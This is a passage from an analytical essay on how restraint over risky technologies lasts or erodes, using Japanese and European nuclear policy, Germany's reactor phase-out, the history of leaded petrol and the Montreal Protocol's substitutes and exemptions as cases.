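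Restarts did not speed up after 2022, as they should have if high fuel prices had been the main cause. Ten reactors had restarted by the end of 2021, and only five more have since. In 2022 the prime minister promised to have nine reactors back by winter and seven more by the summer of 2023, but the government missed both targets.

Local politics also slowed the restarts. By custom, a company needs the consent of the prefecture's governor before it restarts a reactor. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the largest in the world, is in Niigata but supplies the Tokyo region. Restraint lasted partly because the prefecture that had to consent was home to the people who bore the plant's risk, while households elsewhere paid for the imported gas. To win the prefecture over, the national government offered to pay for evacuation routes, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), pledged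 ¥100 billion to the region.

TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted one reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in January 2026, after almost 14 years. The Hormuz crisis did not prompt the restart, which came before the war. Argus Media observes that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was promoting nuclear power well before the fighting disrupted fuel supplies. The crisis has not sped up the next restart either. Paraskova (2026), in *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, reports that TEPCO postponed the restart of the plant's second reactor in November after finding a construction problem.

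The Hamaoka plant shows that the safety reviews can still stop a restart when energy is expensive. In January 2026 it emerged that its owner, the Chubu Electric Power Company, had falsified data on how well the plant would withstand earthquakes. The regulator later announced that the company had tried to hide data from investigators. In September, with fuel prices still high, the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey by the news site Nippon.com. But other companies may have falsified data too, so a reactor that passed its review may be less safe than it appears.

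Japan's official goals changed much faster than its reactor fleet. Earlier energy plans aimed to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible, but the 2025 plan called for maximum use (Hattori, 2026). In June 2026 the economy ministry drafted a target of replacing up to five old reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s (World Nuclear News, *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors*, 2026). Power companies have been reluctant to commit to building the replacements (Ziegler, *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*, 2026).

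Japan's restraint on coal gave way much more quickly. To limit emissions, the government had capped the use of inefficient coal plants at 50 percent of capacity. On March 27, 2026, within a month of the start of the war, it suspended the cap for a year, according to the think tank IEEFA. Nobody had found that coal was less harmful, so this was a clear case of erosion. The same price shock put pressure on Japan's restraint on reactors. The coal rule fell faster because the ministry could suspend it by announcement and the plants were ready to run, while a reactor needed a safety review, local consent and often years of construction work.

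### New laws and actual reactors

Outside Japan, most of the change since 2022 has been in laws and government plans. A new law can be a sign that voters are less afraid, but it exposes nobody to danger until a country runs a reactor that it would otherwise have closed or never built. The table separates changes in laws and plans from reactors that are running as a result.

| Place | Change in law or policy | Change in reactors by late 2026 |
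|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2025 plan calls for maximum use of existing reactors | 15 restarted, ten of them before 2022 |
| Belgium | Parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025 | Some existing reactors will run longer |
| Italy | Lower house passed an enabling law in June 2026 | None |
| Switzerland | Government proposed in 2025 to lift the ban on new reactors | None |
| Taiwan | Vote to restart a plant failed in August 2025 | Last reactor closed in May 2025 |
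| Spain | Parties that favour nuclear power won the November 2026 election | None; first closure still due in 2027 |
| Germany | Phase-out still in force | Last three reactors closed in April 2023 |

Belgium is the clearest case of restraint weakening. A 2003 law banned new reactors and set closing dates for the existing ones. Couture and van de Wiel (2026), in *The Nuclear Renaissance*, a critical report from the consultancy E3 Analytics, date the law's repeal to May 15, 2025, three years after the gas crisis began and before the Hormuz crisis. Concern about climate change may explain part of the decision, because closing reactors usually means burning more gas. Better reactor designs cannot explain it, because Belgium is keeping the same reactors that parliament voted to close more than 20 years earlier.

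Italians voted against nuclear power for the second time in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. On June 4, 2026, the lower house of parliament passed a law that would allow the government to write the rules for a new nuclear programme. The fifteen-year gap is within the ten to thirty years that Csereklyei gave for an accident's effect to wear off. But Italy has no reactors, so its politicians have not yet accepted any nuclear risk.

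Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017 but allowed existing ones to run as long as they are safe. This restraint required little sacrifice, because nobody was about to build a new reactor. In 2025 the government asked parliament to lift the ban.

Taiwan chose a more expensive form of restraint by closing its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three quarters of those who voted wanted to restart the plant, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of all eligible voters. The Hormuz crisis followed. CSIS's *The Hormuz Energy Crisis Generates a Tailwind for Nuclear Energy* reports that Taiwan is among the largest importers of LNG, and that energy prices in Asia since March 2026 have been 50 to 100 percent higher than in February. Taiwan is a good case to watch because it closed its last reactor less than a year before the substitute became expensive,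 and the plant was still standing.

Spain decided in 2019 to close its seven reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, and plans to do so between 2027 and 2035. Conservative parties that want to keep them won the general election at the end of November 2026. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats the result as a verdict on following Germany's example, but acknowledges that energy did not decide the election. Housing costs, inflation and a 2025 blackout across all of Spain and Portugal also mattered.

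These changes will have little effect on electricity supply for years. Nuclear Engineering International quotes a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that nuclear output in the European Union will stay broadly stable through 2030. Couture and van de Wiel estimate that a new reactor takes 125 to 213 months to build, or roughly 10 to 18 years. A country that legalises reactors during a price shock is therefore preparing for later shocks, and it can still reverse the decision before spending much money.

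### The 2026 energy shock and data centres

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as summarised in World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026), treats the Hormuz crisis as a turning point. The Gulf's customers had lost a cumulative 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas. Many countries responded by confirming or strengthening plans for nuclear power or extending the lives of existing reactors, and some are reconsidering restrictions. The agency compares this to the 1970s, when the oil crisis led France to start its reactor-building programme.

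In the IEA's scenario based on governments' stated policies, the world's nuclear capacity grows from 420 gigawatts in 2024 to 886 in 2050, up from the 728 projected in the previous year's edition. The IEA does not present its scenarios as forecasts, and they depend on governments carrying out policies that they have often abandoned.

Construction is firmer evidence of a revival, though it does less to show that the crisis caused it. Nearly 90 gigawatts of new capacity were under construction in mid-2026, the most for over 35 years. Companies must have decided on almost all of it before the war, which was then only a few months old, because preparing to build a reactor takes years. Most of the construction is also in countries that never adopted a phase-out. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, counts about 70 reactors under construction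 worldwide, nearly 40 of them in China.

The shock raised prices much more in some places than in others, which helps to separate the effect of expensive fuel from other causes. In the second quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity cost over 30 percent more than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, but about the same in the United States, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Much of the increase in the agency's projections was in China and the United States, but if expensive substitutes were driving the revival, the largest increases should have been in Europe and Japan.

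Demand explains the American increase better. Data centres, which need a steady supply day and night, are helping to push up the country's electricity use by close to 2 percent in 2026. The *World Energy Outlook* lists data centres and AI among new sources of demand that strengthen the case for nuclear power. Japan's 2025 plan also cited the electricity that data centres for generative AI would need. The cost of restraint can therefore rise even when the price of the substitute stays the same, because people want more of what the technology provides.

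The United States is trying to revive three closed nuclear plants, in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Iowa, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. Arab News' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that all three closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive. Their owners were saving money, so the revivals are not examples of restraint fading as people forget an accident. This applies even to the Pennsylvania plant, which is at Three Mile Island. The reactor being revived there was undamaged when its neighbour melted in 1979, and it ran until 2019. Customers are now willing to pay more for the plants' power. Microsoft has signed a 20-year contract for the output of the Three Mile Island reactor, which should restart in late 2027, and Google has contracted for power from the Iowa plant, due back in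 2029.

### Why Germany did not turn back

Germany is the hardest case for the claim, because it kept closing reactors through the worst energy crisis in its recent history. It had first decided to close them before Fukushima. Around 2000, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people joined protests across the country, and the government suspended the extensions almost at once. By May 2011 it had returned to the 2022 deadline.

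Germany then had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. Eight older ones went offline within days of the accident and never restarted. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated what the closures cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output, and used it to predict how much each plant would have generated each hour with and without the closures. By the model's estimates, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output.

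Jarvis and colleagues put the phase-out's cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. Their 2020 draft had put it at $12 billion, a difference that shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Hourly records for individual plants begin only in 2015, so the researchers had to estimate how plants behave from a period when half the reactors had already closed. Even so, they conclude that policymakers would have had to overestimate the danger of an accident significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile.

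The published estimate comes to roughly €36 to €96 per person per year across some 83 million residents, too little for most people to have noticed. Nobody dying of lung disease could trace their illness to a particular reactor closure. The average wholesale price of electricity fell from about $71 per megawatt-hour in 2010 to $42 in 2017, while coal became cheaper and Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity. Prices would have fallen further with the reactors running, but customers could not see the difference on their bills. Most electricity producers gained from prices staying higher than they otherwise would have been, so they had little reason to object. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out.

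For the first ten years, Germany fits the claim if cost means what people notice they are giving up, but fits badly if it means what they actually lose. The same was true of Japan's winter deaths. People start restraint when they feel in danger, and they seem to end it only when they notice what they are giving up.

In 2022 German gas prices rose to several times their usual level while the country's last three reactors were due to close on December 31. The government kept them open for another three and a half months and shut them down on April 15, 2023. If cost had been decisive, it would probably have extended their operation much longer.

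Several circumstances make this less surprising. The three reactors supplied only about 6 percent of Germany's electricity, and much of the missing gas had gone to heating and industry, where a reactor could not quickly replace it. By April 2023 gas prices had fallen far below their peak. The owners had spent a decade preparing to close the plants and had ordered no new fuel. The Greens, a party that grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, were also in the governing coalition. The reactors' limited contribution and the fall in gas prices reduced the cost of closing, which is consistent with the claim, but the Greens' influence is a rival explanation. Even so, closing working reactors while energy was still scarce is evidence that conviction can outweigh a moderate cost.

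The 2026 shock has not brought Germany's reactors back either, this time mainly because of their physical condition. Chancellor Friedrich Merz says he regrets the phase-out but calls it irreversible, because the plants' operators have told him they are "too far along with demolition." No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it.

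In Germany, as in the United States, closing a working reactor costs much more than forgoing a new one. Germany's restraint was therefore most expensive while its old reactors could still run, and it became much cheaper once workers had begun dismantling them.

Japan, by contrast, kept 33 of its 54 reactors operable. This made it possible to restart them relatively cheaply, and companies have restarted 15 so far. If the American plants restart as planned, they will show that a closed reactor can sometimes return to service even after decommissioning has begun. The German closures may therefore be "irreversible" partly because politicians and power companies are unwilling to pay to reverse them.

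## Leaded petrol, suspended in 1925 and back on sale in 1926

In the dispute over leaded petrol, people disagreed about whether a substitute existed, whereas everyone knew that imported gas could replace the reactors Japan shut down. The American companies that made the lead additive said publicly that there was no substitute, although their own researchers had tested several.

It therefore helps to distinguish *actual substitutes*, which would work at some price, from *perceived substitutes*, which decision-makers believe would work. If perceived substitutes matter more, a company can weaken restraint by persuading officials that nothing else would work.

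### What lead did for engines

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air in a cylinder before a spark ignites them, and higher compression gets more work out of each gallon. But with the petrol of the 1920s, high compression made the mixture burn much too fast. This caused "knock", a rattling noise that could come with damage to the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), told a federal conference that cars used only about 5 percent of the energy in petrol. Without knock, he said, engineers could build engines at least 50 percent more efficient (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

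In December 1921 GM's researchers found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, even at one part in 1,300. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to Kovarik's history of the fuel, *Ethyl* (2005). Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and the chemical company DuPont manufactured it.

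Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and motorists bought about 300 million gallons in the next 27 months. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, so leaded petrol was still a small part of the market. Existing cars could run without it, and carmakers had not yet redesigned their engines to take advantage of it. A halt in 1925 would have affected drivers very little. The companies stood to lose much more, because they expected sales to grow and carmakers to design engines for leaded petrol.

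### From the Bayway deaths to the suspension

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that five of the 49 workers died within days and 35 others suffered severe poisoning. Workers had already died at plants run by GM and DuPont, but few outsiders had connected the deaths.

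These workers had handled the concentrated compound, while motorists bought it heavily diluted. Critics worried that exhaust would still endanger the public by slowly spreading lead through every city. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. On October 31 the US Bureau of Mines announced that tests on animals had found little danger from exhaust. The announcement reassured few critics, because GM had paid for the tests and the Ethyl Corporation had the right to approve the results before publication.

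The company stopped distributing the additive on May 5, 1925. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the Surgeon General's conference on May 20, but the government's records give the earlier date. One delegate also pointed out during the conference that the fuel was already off the market.

The federal government had no power to ban leaded petrol. Some delegates at the conference wanted a resolution calling for sales to stop until scientists had studied the danger. Frank Howard, representing the Ethyl Corporation, said the company would "object most strenuously" to this, and the conference instead endorsed the company's own decision to suspend sales temporarily. Except where local bans applied, the decision to resume sales rested with the people losing money from the halt.

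### The committee's study

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts, who reported in January 1926. Their study, published in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), covered 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some firms still had stocks of the additive. The investigators compared 77 drivers who used leaded petrol with 36 who did not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who did not. They also examined 61 men from factories with a known lead hazard, to check that their methods could detect lead poisoning.

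The doctors and laboratory staff did not know which group each man belonged to. They measured the lead in each man's faeces and looked for spotted red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead. The two groups of drivers had practically identical results. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, but had no detectable symptoms. About 15 percent of those who handled it excreted lead above a certain level, compared with more than 80 percent of the factory workers.

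This test was careful, but it could detect only poisoning that appears within about two years, the typical length of exposure. It included no children and could not reproduce a city where nearly every car burned leaded petrol. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel at that time, provided that regulations controlled it. But it warned that widespread use might create very different conditions and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged the government to continue the research.

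The government did not continue research into the hazards of leaded petrol. Rosner and Markowitz report that Ethyl's own scientists took over the work, led by Robert Kehoe, who found no evidence of a hazard. Independent research largely stalled for 40 years.

Production had stopped for more than nine months. By September 1926, Standard Oil filling stations had big signs announcing that "Ethyl is back", according to *Ethyl Gas*, a sarcastic article in the communist *Daily Worker* (Sparks, 1926).

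Lifting the suspension was partly justified as far as factory workers' safety was concerned. DuPont said it had corrected the ventilation at a plant where men had died, and that nobody there had shown symptoms since. This was weak evidence, because the plant had run for only about six weeks between the repair and the suspension. The government also proposed rules on ventilation and medical examinations, but left it to the states to adopt them.

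For the public, the return to sale was closer to an erosion of restraint. The study had shown that leaded petrol did not quickly make drivers ill, but the critics mainly feared slow poisoning, and nobody had shown that this danger was smaller than they thought.

### Whether a substitute existed

In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that could stop engine knock. At the conference a month later, Howard called it an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil go further. Kettering's testimony was more revealing, because he listed other ways to stop knock and explained why he had rejected them. He gave the amounts below, except the figure for alcohol, which is Kovarik's.

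| Additive | Share of the fuel needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tetraethyl lead | about 0.08 percent | Poisonous |
| Aniline | about 2 percent | Too little available |
| Iodine | about 3 percent | Too little available |
| Ethyl alcohol | 10 to 20 percent | Price and supply, both disputed |
| Benzol (mostly benzene) | 40 percent, the laboratory's benchmark | Large volumes needed |

Kovarik's research in company archives shows that the companies took some of these alternatives seriously. Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. In September 1925, four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzol blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. Standard Oil's own benzol blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that leaded petrol could not replace it.

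Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the Development of Tetraethyl Lead*, finds that GM first wanted high-compression engines partly because they would make it easier to switch cars to alcohol when oil ran short. The company apparently dropped the plan to switch in the mid-1920s, once oil proved plentiful.

Alcohol worked, but it might not have been a cheap replacement for lead. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Vaclav Smil, lists three disadvantages that held alcohol back, including that it cost more than petrol and producers could not supply enough. Treating all 12 billion gallons of American petrol would have taken 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol a year.

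Replacing only the leaded petrol that people were buying would have been much easier. Sales had averaged about 133 million gallons a year, so a blend with the same effect would have needed 13 to 27 million gallons of alcohol a year. The Ford Motor Company told a committee member in 1925 that alcohol reportedly cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10 percent blend would have cost 1 to 2 cents, partly offset by the petrol it replaced. Ford was GM's competitor and the figure was second-hand, but it suggests that the extra cost was small at first.

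Substitutes were therefore good enough for the market of 1925, but probably not for the market the companies hoped to build. New York City kept its ban for more than three years, well after sales had resumed elsewhere, which is further evidence that going without lead cost little at the time.

### How much the belief mattered

The companies held most of the evidence about substitutes. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, told Kettering during a break in the conference that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. According to a GM researcher who was there, Kettering offered her twice her salary to name one, and she replied that she would not work for him. The *New York World* reported that the organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope.

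People demanded more proof of harm because they believed that lead had no substitute. Rosner and Markowitz describe public health officials who accepted that the country urgently needed to save oil and therefore wanted overwhelming evidence before they would support a ban. If they had known of an alternative, they might have asked the companies to prove that lead was safe.

The assumption that no substitute existed also affected whether anyone looked for one, because people who assume this may never do the work that would produce a substitute. Hamilton told the conference about a solvent that British factories had used on the wings of military aircraft during the First World War. About 92 workers fell ill and 12 died. Members of Parliament asked about each death, and in 1917 the government announced that its chemists had found a replacement. C.-E. A. Winslow, a member of the committee, urged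 an intensive search for safer petrol additives, but nobody acted on his advice.

The companies knew about the alternatives and brought leaded petrol back anyway, so better-informed officials would not necessarily have kept it off the market. The committee based its verdict on its medical findings and did not mention a lack of substitutes. The belief that lead had no substitute probably mattered most by discouraging states from passing their own bans. The companies' incentives better explain why the voluntary halt ended.

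The companies also influenced how dangerous the product seemed. The name "Ethyl" left out the word lead. In a letter to the company's president, the US Public Health Service (1928) complained that warning signs on pumps were not effective enough. Some of the government's advisers had wanted the signs to stress "LEAD" instead. When lawyers fought over the fuel again in 1974, none of them knew about the controversy of the 1920s.

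### Why lead finally left petrol

The later phase-out began with a 1970 law aimed at other pollutants, in which Congress required cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM's preferred solution was the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses platinum to turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. GM had once expected large profits from leaded petrol, but the lead now made it harder to sell cars. GM had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, after at least four years of work on converters.

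Evidence of harm was accumulating at the same time. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, after allowing for family background. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a recent systematic review, concludes that no level of lead is safe.

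But the government acted before most of this evidence existed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed its first limit on health grounds in February 1972, when few published studies supported one, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Kovarik gives the main steps that followed:

- **1973:** The EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead gradually from January 1975. The average gallon then contained 2.2 grams.
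- **1974–76:** The Ethyl Corporation sued and won, but a full appeals court reversed the decision. It held that the EPA could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm.
- **1975:** Carmakers began fitting converters to new cars, and filling stations began selling unleaded petrol for them.
- **1985–86:** The EPA cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985, and to 0.1 the following January.
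- **1996:** A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect. It had made up only 0.6 percent of petrol sales the year before.

Changed interests best explain why the phase-out started, because converters gave carmakers a reason to want unleaded petrol and refiners a growing market for it. Concern about health better explains the deep cuts of 1985 and 1986. Those cuts applied to the 40 percent of petrol that still contained lead, much of it for older cars without converters. Cars with converters already used unleaded fuel, so carmakers' and refiners' interests do not explain the cuts. A 1985 EPA study estimated that lead had been causing as many as 5,000 heart disease deaths a year, according to Type Investigations (2000).

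Cheaper substitutes made the change affordable but did not cause it. Refiners could raise petrol's resistance to knock by rearranging its molecules or adding alcohols, and they had been improving these methods for decades. In 1996 the World Bank called the alternatives commercially available and put the health savings from switching at more than ten times the cost. But no powerful industry stood to gain from the change until the 1970 law created one by making converters necessary. Regulation later created a market for replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals in much the same way.

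Sellers of lead kept trying to make the substitute look worse. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a case study of New Zealand, describes newspaper advertisements by the additive maker Octel headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer". Octel warned that high-octane unleaded fuel would put more benzene, a carcinogen, into exhaust. In late 1994 New Zealand's energy minister began to waver on the phase-out, citing benzene. The concern had some basis, but Octel's advertisements did not mention that leaded petrol also contained likely carcinogens.

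Most of Europe had banned leaded petrol by 2000, and 25 African countries agreed on a phase-out plan in 2001. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road vehicles, stopped in 2021. Many small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel. Lead was also hardest to replace in aircraft in 1925, when a US Navy officer told the Surgeon General's conference that the Navy had no other satisfactory fuel.

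## Ozone-destroying chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the usual example of restraint that lasted because a cheap substitute existed. It is a better test of that explanation than reactors or petrol, because the same few chemicals had many uses, some much harder to replace than others. But most of the substitutes were not yet on sale when governments signed the treaty, so it is unclear whether the substitutes or the restraint came first.

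### How the chemicals destroy ozone

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for the lead additive in petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a non-toxic, non-flammable replacement. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronics.

CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. There, sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone (O₃) and then with single oxygen atoms:

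Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in another compound. Bromine does the same. It comes from halons, used in fire extinguishers, and from methyl bromide, a pesticide. Ozone losses are worst over Antarctica. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat explains that a ring of winds there traps very cold air, and the clouds that form in it speed up the destruction. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

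### An alarm without an accident

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. Americans bought fewer spray cans, and their government banned most CFC sprays from 1978. Concern then faded, and world CFC production began to grow again in the 1980s.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their stations had fallen by more than a third. This "ozone hole" alarmed people much as a disaster would, although the loss had been building for about a decade and nobody could name a person it had killed. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The most direct evidence, from research flights over Antarctica, came out two weeks later.

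The ozone hole also differs from most disasters in that it returns every spring, and scientists measure it each time. These yearly reminders may be part of why restraint lasted, whatever it cost. After a flood, by contrast, Americans gradually dropped their flood insurance.

The original protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments then tightened it twice, agreeing in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in 1992 to end it by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

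### What the treaty cost, and who gained

The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol and rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change because Americans stood to gain from the first and lose from the second. In the late 1980s the EPA estimated the Montreal Protocol's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits at $3,575 billion. The benefits would have been $1,373 billion even if no other country had taken part. For Kyoto, Sunstein cites estimates of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits.

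The ozone figures include skin cancers avoided as late as 2165, and no forecast is reliable that far ahead. But even if the EPA had overestimated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 65, they would still have exceeded the costs to the United States. These estimates also date from before anyone knew whether the treaty would hold, so nobody inferred the low cost from the treaty's success.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss. These objections weaken Sunstein's account of Kyoto more than his account of Montreal. If anything, the second supports the claim about substitutes, since a country can replace a few chemicals much more easily than it can replace most of its energy supply.

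Britain's position is harder to explain by national costs. Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit the chemicals (Orszag and Dinan 2008, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Yet Europeans still used CFCs heavily in spray cans, where replacing them was cheapest, so the first cuts should have cost Britain less than the United States. But British and other European producers exported a large share of their output, and their interests explain Britain's position better than the cost to the country does.

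DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, had fought regulation for years, but in September 1986 it endorsed international limits. Its chairman still told three senators on March 4, 1988, that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel found that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, the company promised to stop making CFCs.

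New evidence is the obvious explanation for the timing of that promise, but DuPont also had little to lose, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Many companies could make CFCs, which were cheap, but few had done the research needed to make replacements, which would sell for several times as much. Customers would not pay more for a replacement while CFCs remained on sale, so a ban on all producers would give DuPont a market it could not create alone.

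In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why other countries did not leave the work to the United States. Everyone shares the ozone layer, so a country outside the treaty could have enjoyed the benefits while its factories took over the CFC trade. To prevent this, the treaty restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, so countries that stayed out would lose customers. Members also pay for much of the transition in developing countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed at their November 2026 meeting on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, just over half of it new money.

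In Barrett's account, governments can prolong restraint without improving the substitute, by making restraint expensive to abandon. This adds to the claim that the quality of the substitute decides how long restraint lasts. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol.

### Easy and difficult uses

Comparing uses covered by the treaty is the cleanest test of the claim. The chemicals all damaged the ozone layer, and the same governments regulated them in response to the same alarm. They differed mainly in how well people could do without them.

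| Use | Replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon gases and hand pumps, often cheaper | United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978 |
| Cleaning electronics | Water-based cleaning, or methods that need no cleaning | Rich countries stopped by about 1996 |
| New refrigerators and car air conditioners | New fluids, at higher cost | Rich countries switched by the mid-1990s |
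| Asthma inhalers | New propellants, tested drug by drug | Last American CFC inhalers left the market at the end of 2013 |
| Fumigating soil | Other pesticides, often less effective | Exemptions began in 2005; one country still had one for 2025 |
| Fire suppression in aircraft | No accepted replacement for some systems | Airlines still use recycled halon |

The claim predicts this order, but the treaty's rules partly guarantee it. Members may grant an "essential use" exemption only if a use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no technically and economically feasible alternative. The test for a "critical use" of methyl bromide is similar, except that the applicant must show that going without it would significantly disrupt a market. The comparison is therefore better evidence that governments anticipated pressure and wrote exceptions for it than that restraint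 eroded under pressure.

The exemptions are still useful as a numerical measure of how hard a chemical is to replace. Farmers pumped methyl bromide into soil to kill weeds, worms and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. American law originally required production to end by January 2001, but Congress moved the date to 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2004), matching the treaty's slower timetable.

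Growers were still not ready to give up methyl bromide. For 2005, the treaty's members granted rich countries exemptions for over 12,500 tonnes and later added more than 2,600, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth (2004). For 2006, they allowed over 11,700 tonnes and provisionally allowed another 3,000. The reason given was that methyl bromide had no economically viable substitute.

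The United States received most of this. Its baseline was the 25,528 tonnes of 1991 given in EPA's *Other Regulatory Information*. The amounts that members authorised, listed in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, fell steadily:

| Year | Authorised for the United States | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 9,550 tonnes | 37 percent |
| 2007 | about 6,750 tonnes | 26 percent |
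| 2009 | about 4,260 tonnes | 17 percent |
| 2011 | about 2,060 tonnes | 8 percent |
| 2013 | about 560 tonnes | 2 percent |

The last American critical-use exemption for methyl bromide covered 2016. Growers had switched to mixtures of other fumigants and to plastic films that hold the gas in the soil, so a smaller dose works. By 2025 only one country had a critical-use exemption, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the protocol's members have since decided that their methyl bromide experts need to report only every two years.

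These figures reflect political influence as well as chemistry. Strawberry growers were few, knew exactly what they stood to lose and prepared the evidence for their own applications. Some of the early tonnage probably went to farms that could have managed without it. But growers had as much reason to lobby in 2013 as in 2005, so fading influence probably does not explain a fall of 94 percent. A more likely explanation is that alternatives improved and members became less willing to accept claims that there were none.

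The case for exempting inhalers was stronger, because a new propellant changes how much of a drug reaches the lungs, so companies had to reformulate each medicine and run trials. Rich countries used thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year for inhalers in the late 1990s. The treaty's members authorised 385 tonnes for American inhalers in 2008 and 92 tonnes in 2010, the last year for which the United States received an exemption.

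Patients paid more when the most common CFC inhalers left the American market at the end of 2008, because patented products replaced inexpensive generic ones. One non-prescription inhaler left the market at the end of 2011, and its CFC-free version went on sale only after regulators approved it in 2018. Restraint held despite the inconvenience and expense, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the claim. The patients who lost out were scattered, while the companies that sold patented inhalers gained.

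### Substitutes that regulation created

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, argues that the Montreal Protocol increased research on substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, and disputes the view that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were available. If the treaty did increase this research, the substitutes are partly a result of restraint, and their existence cannot fully explain it.

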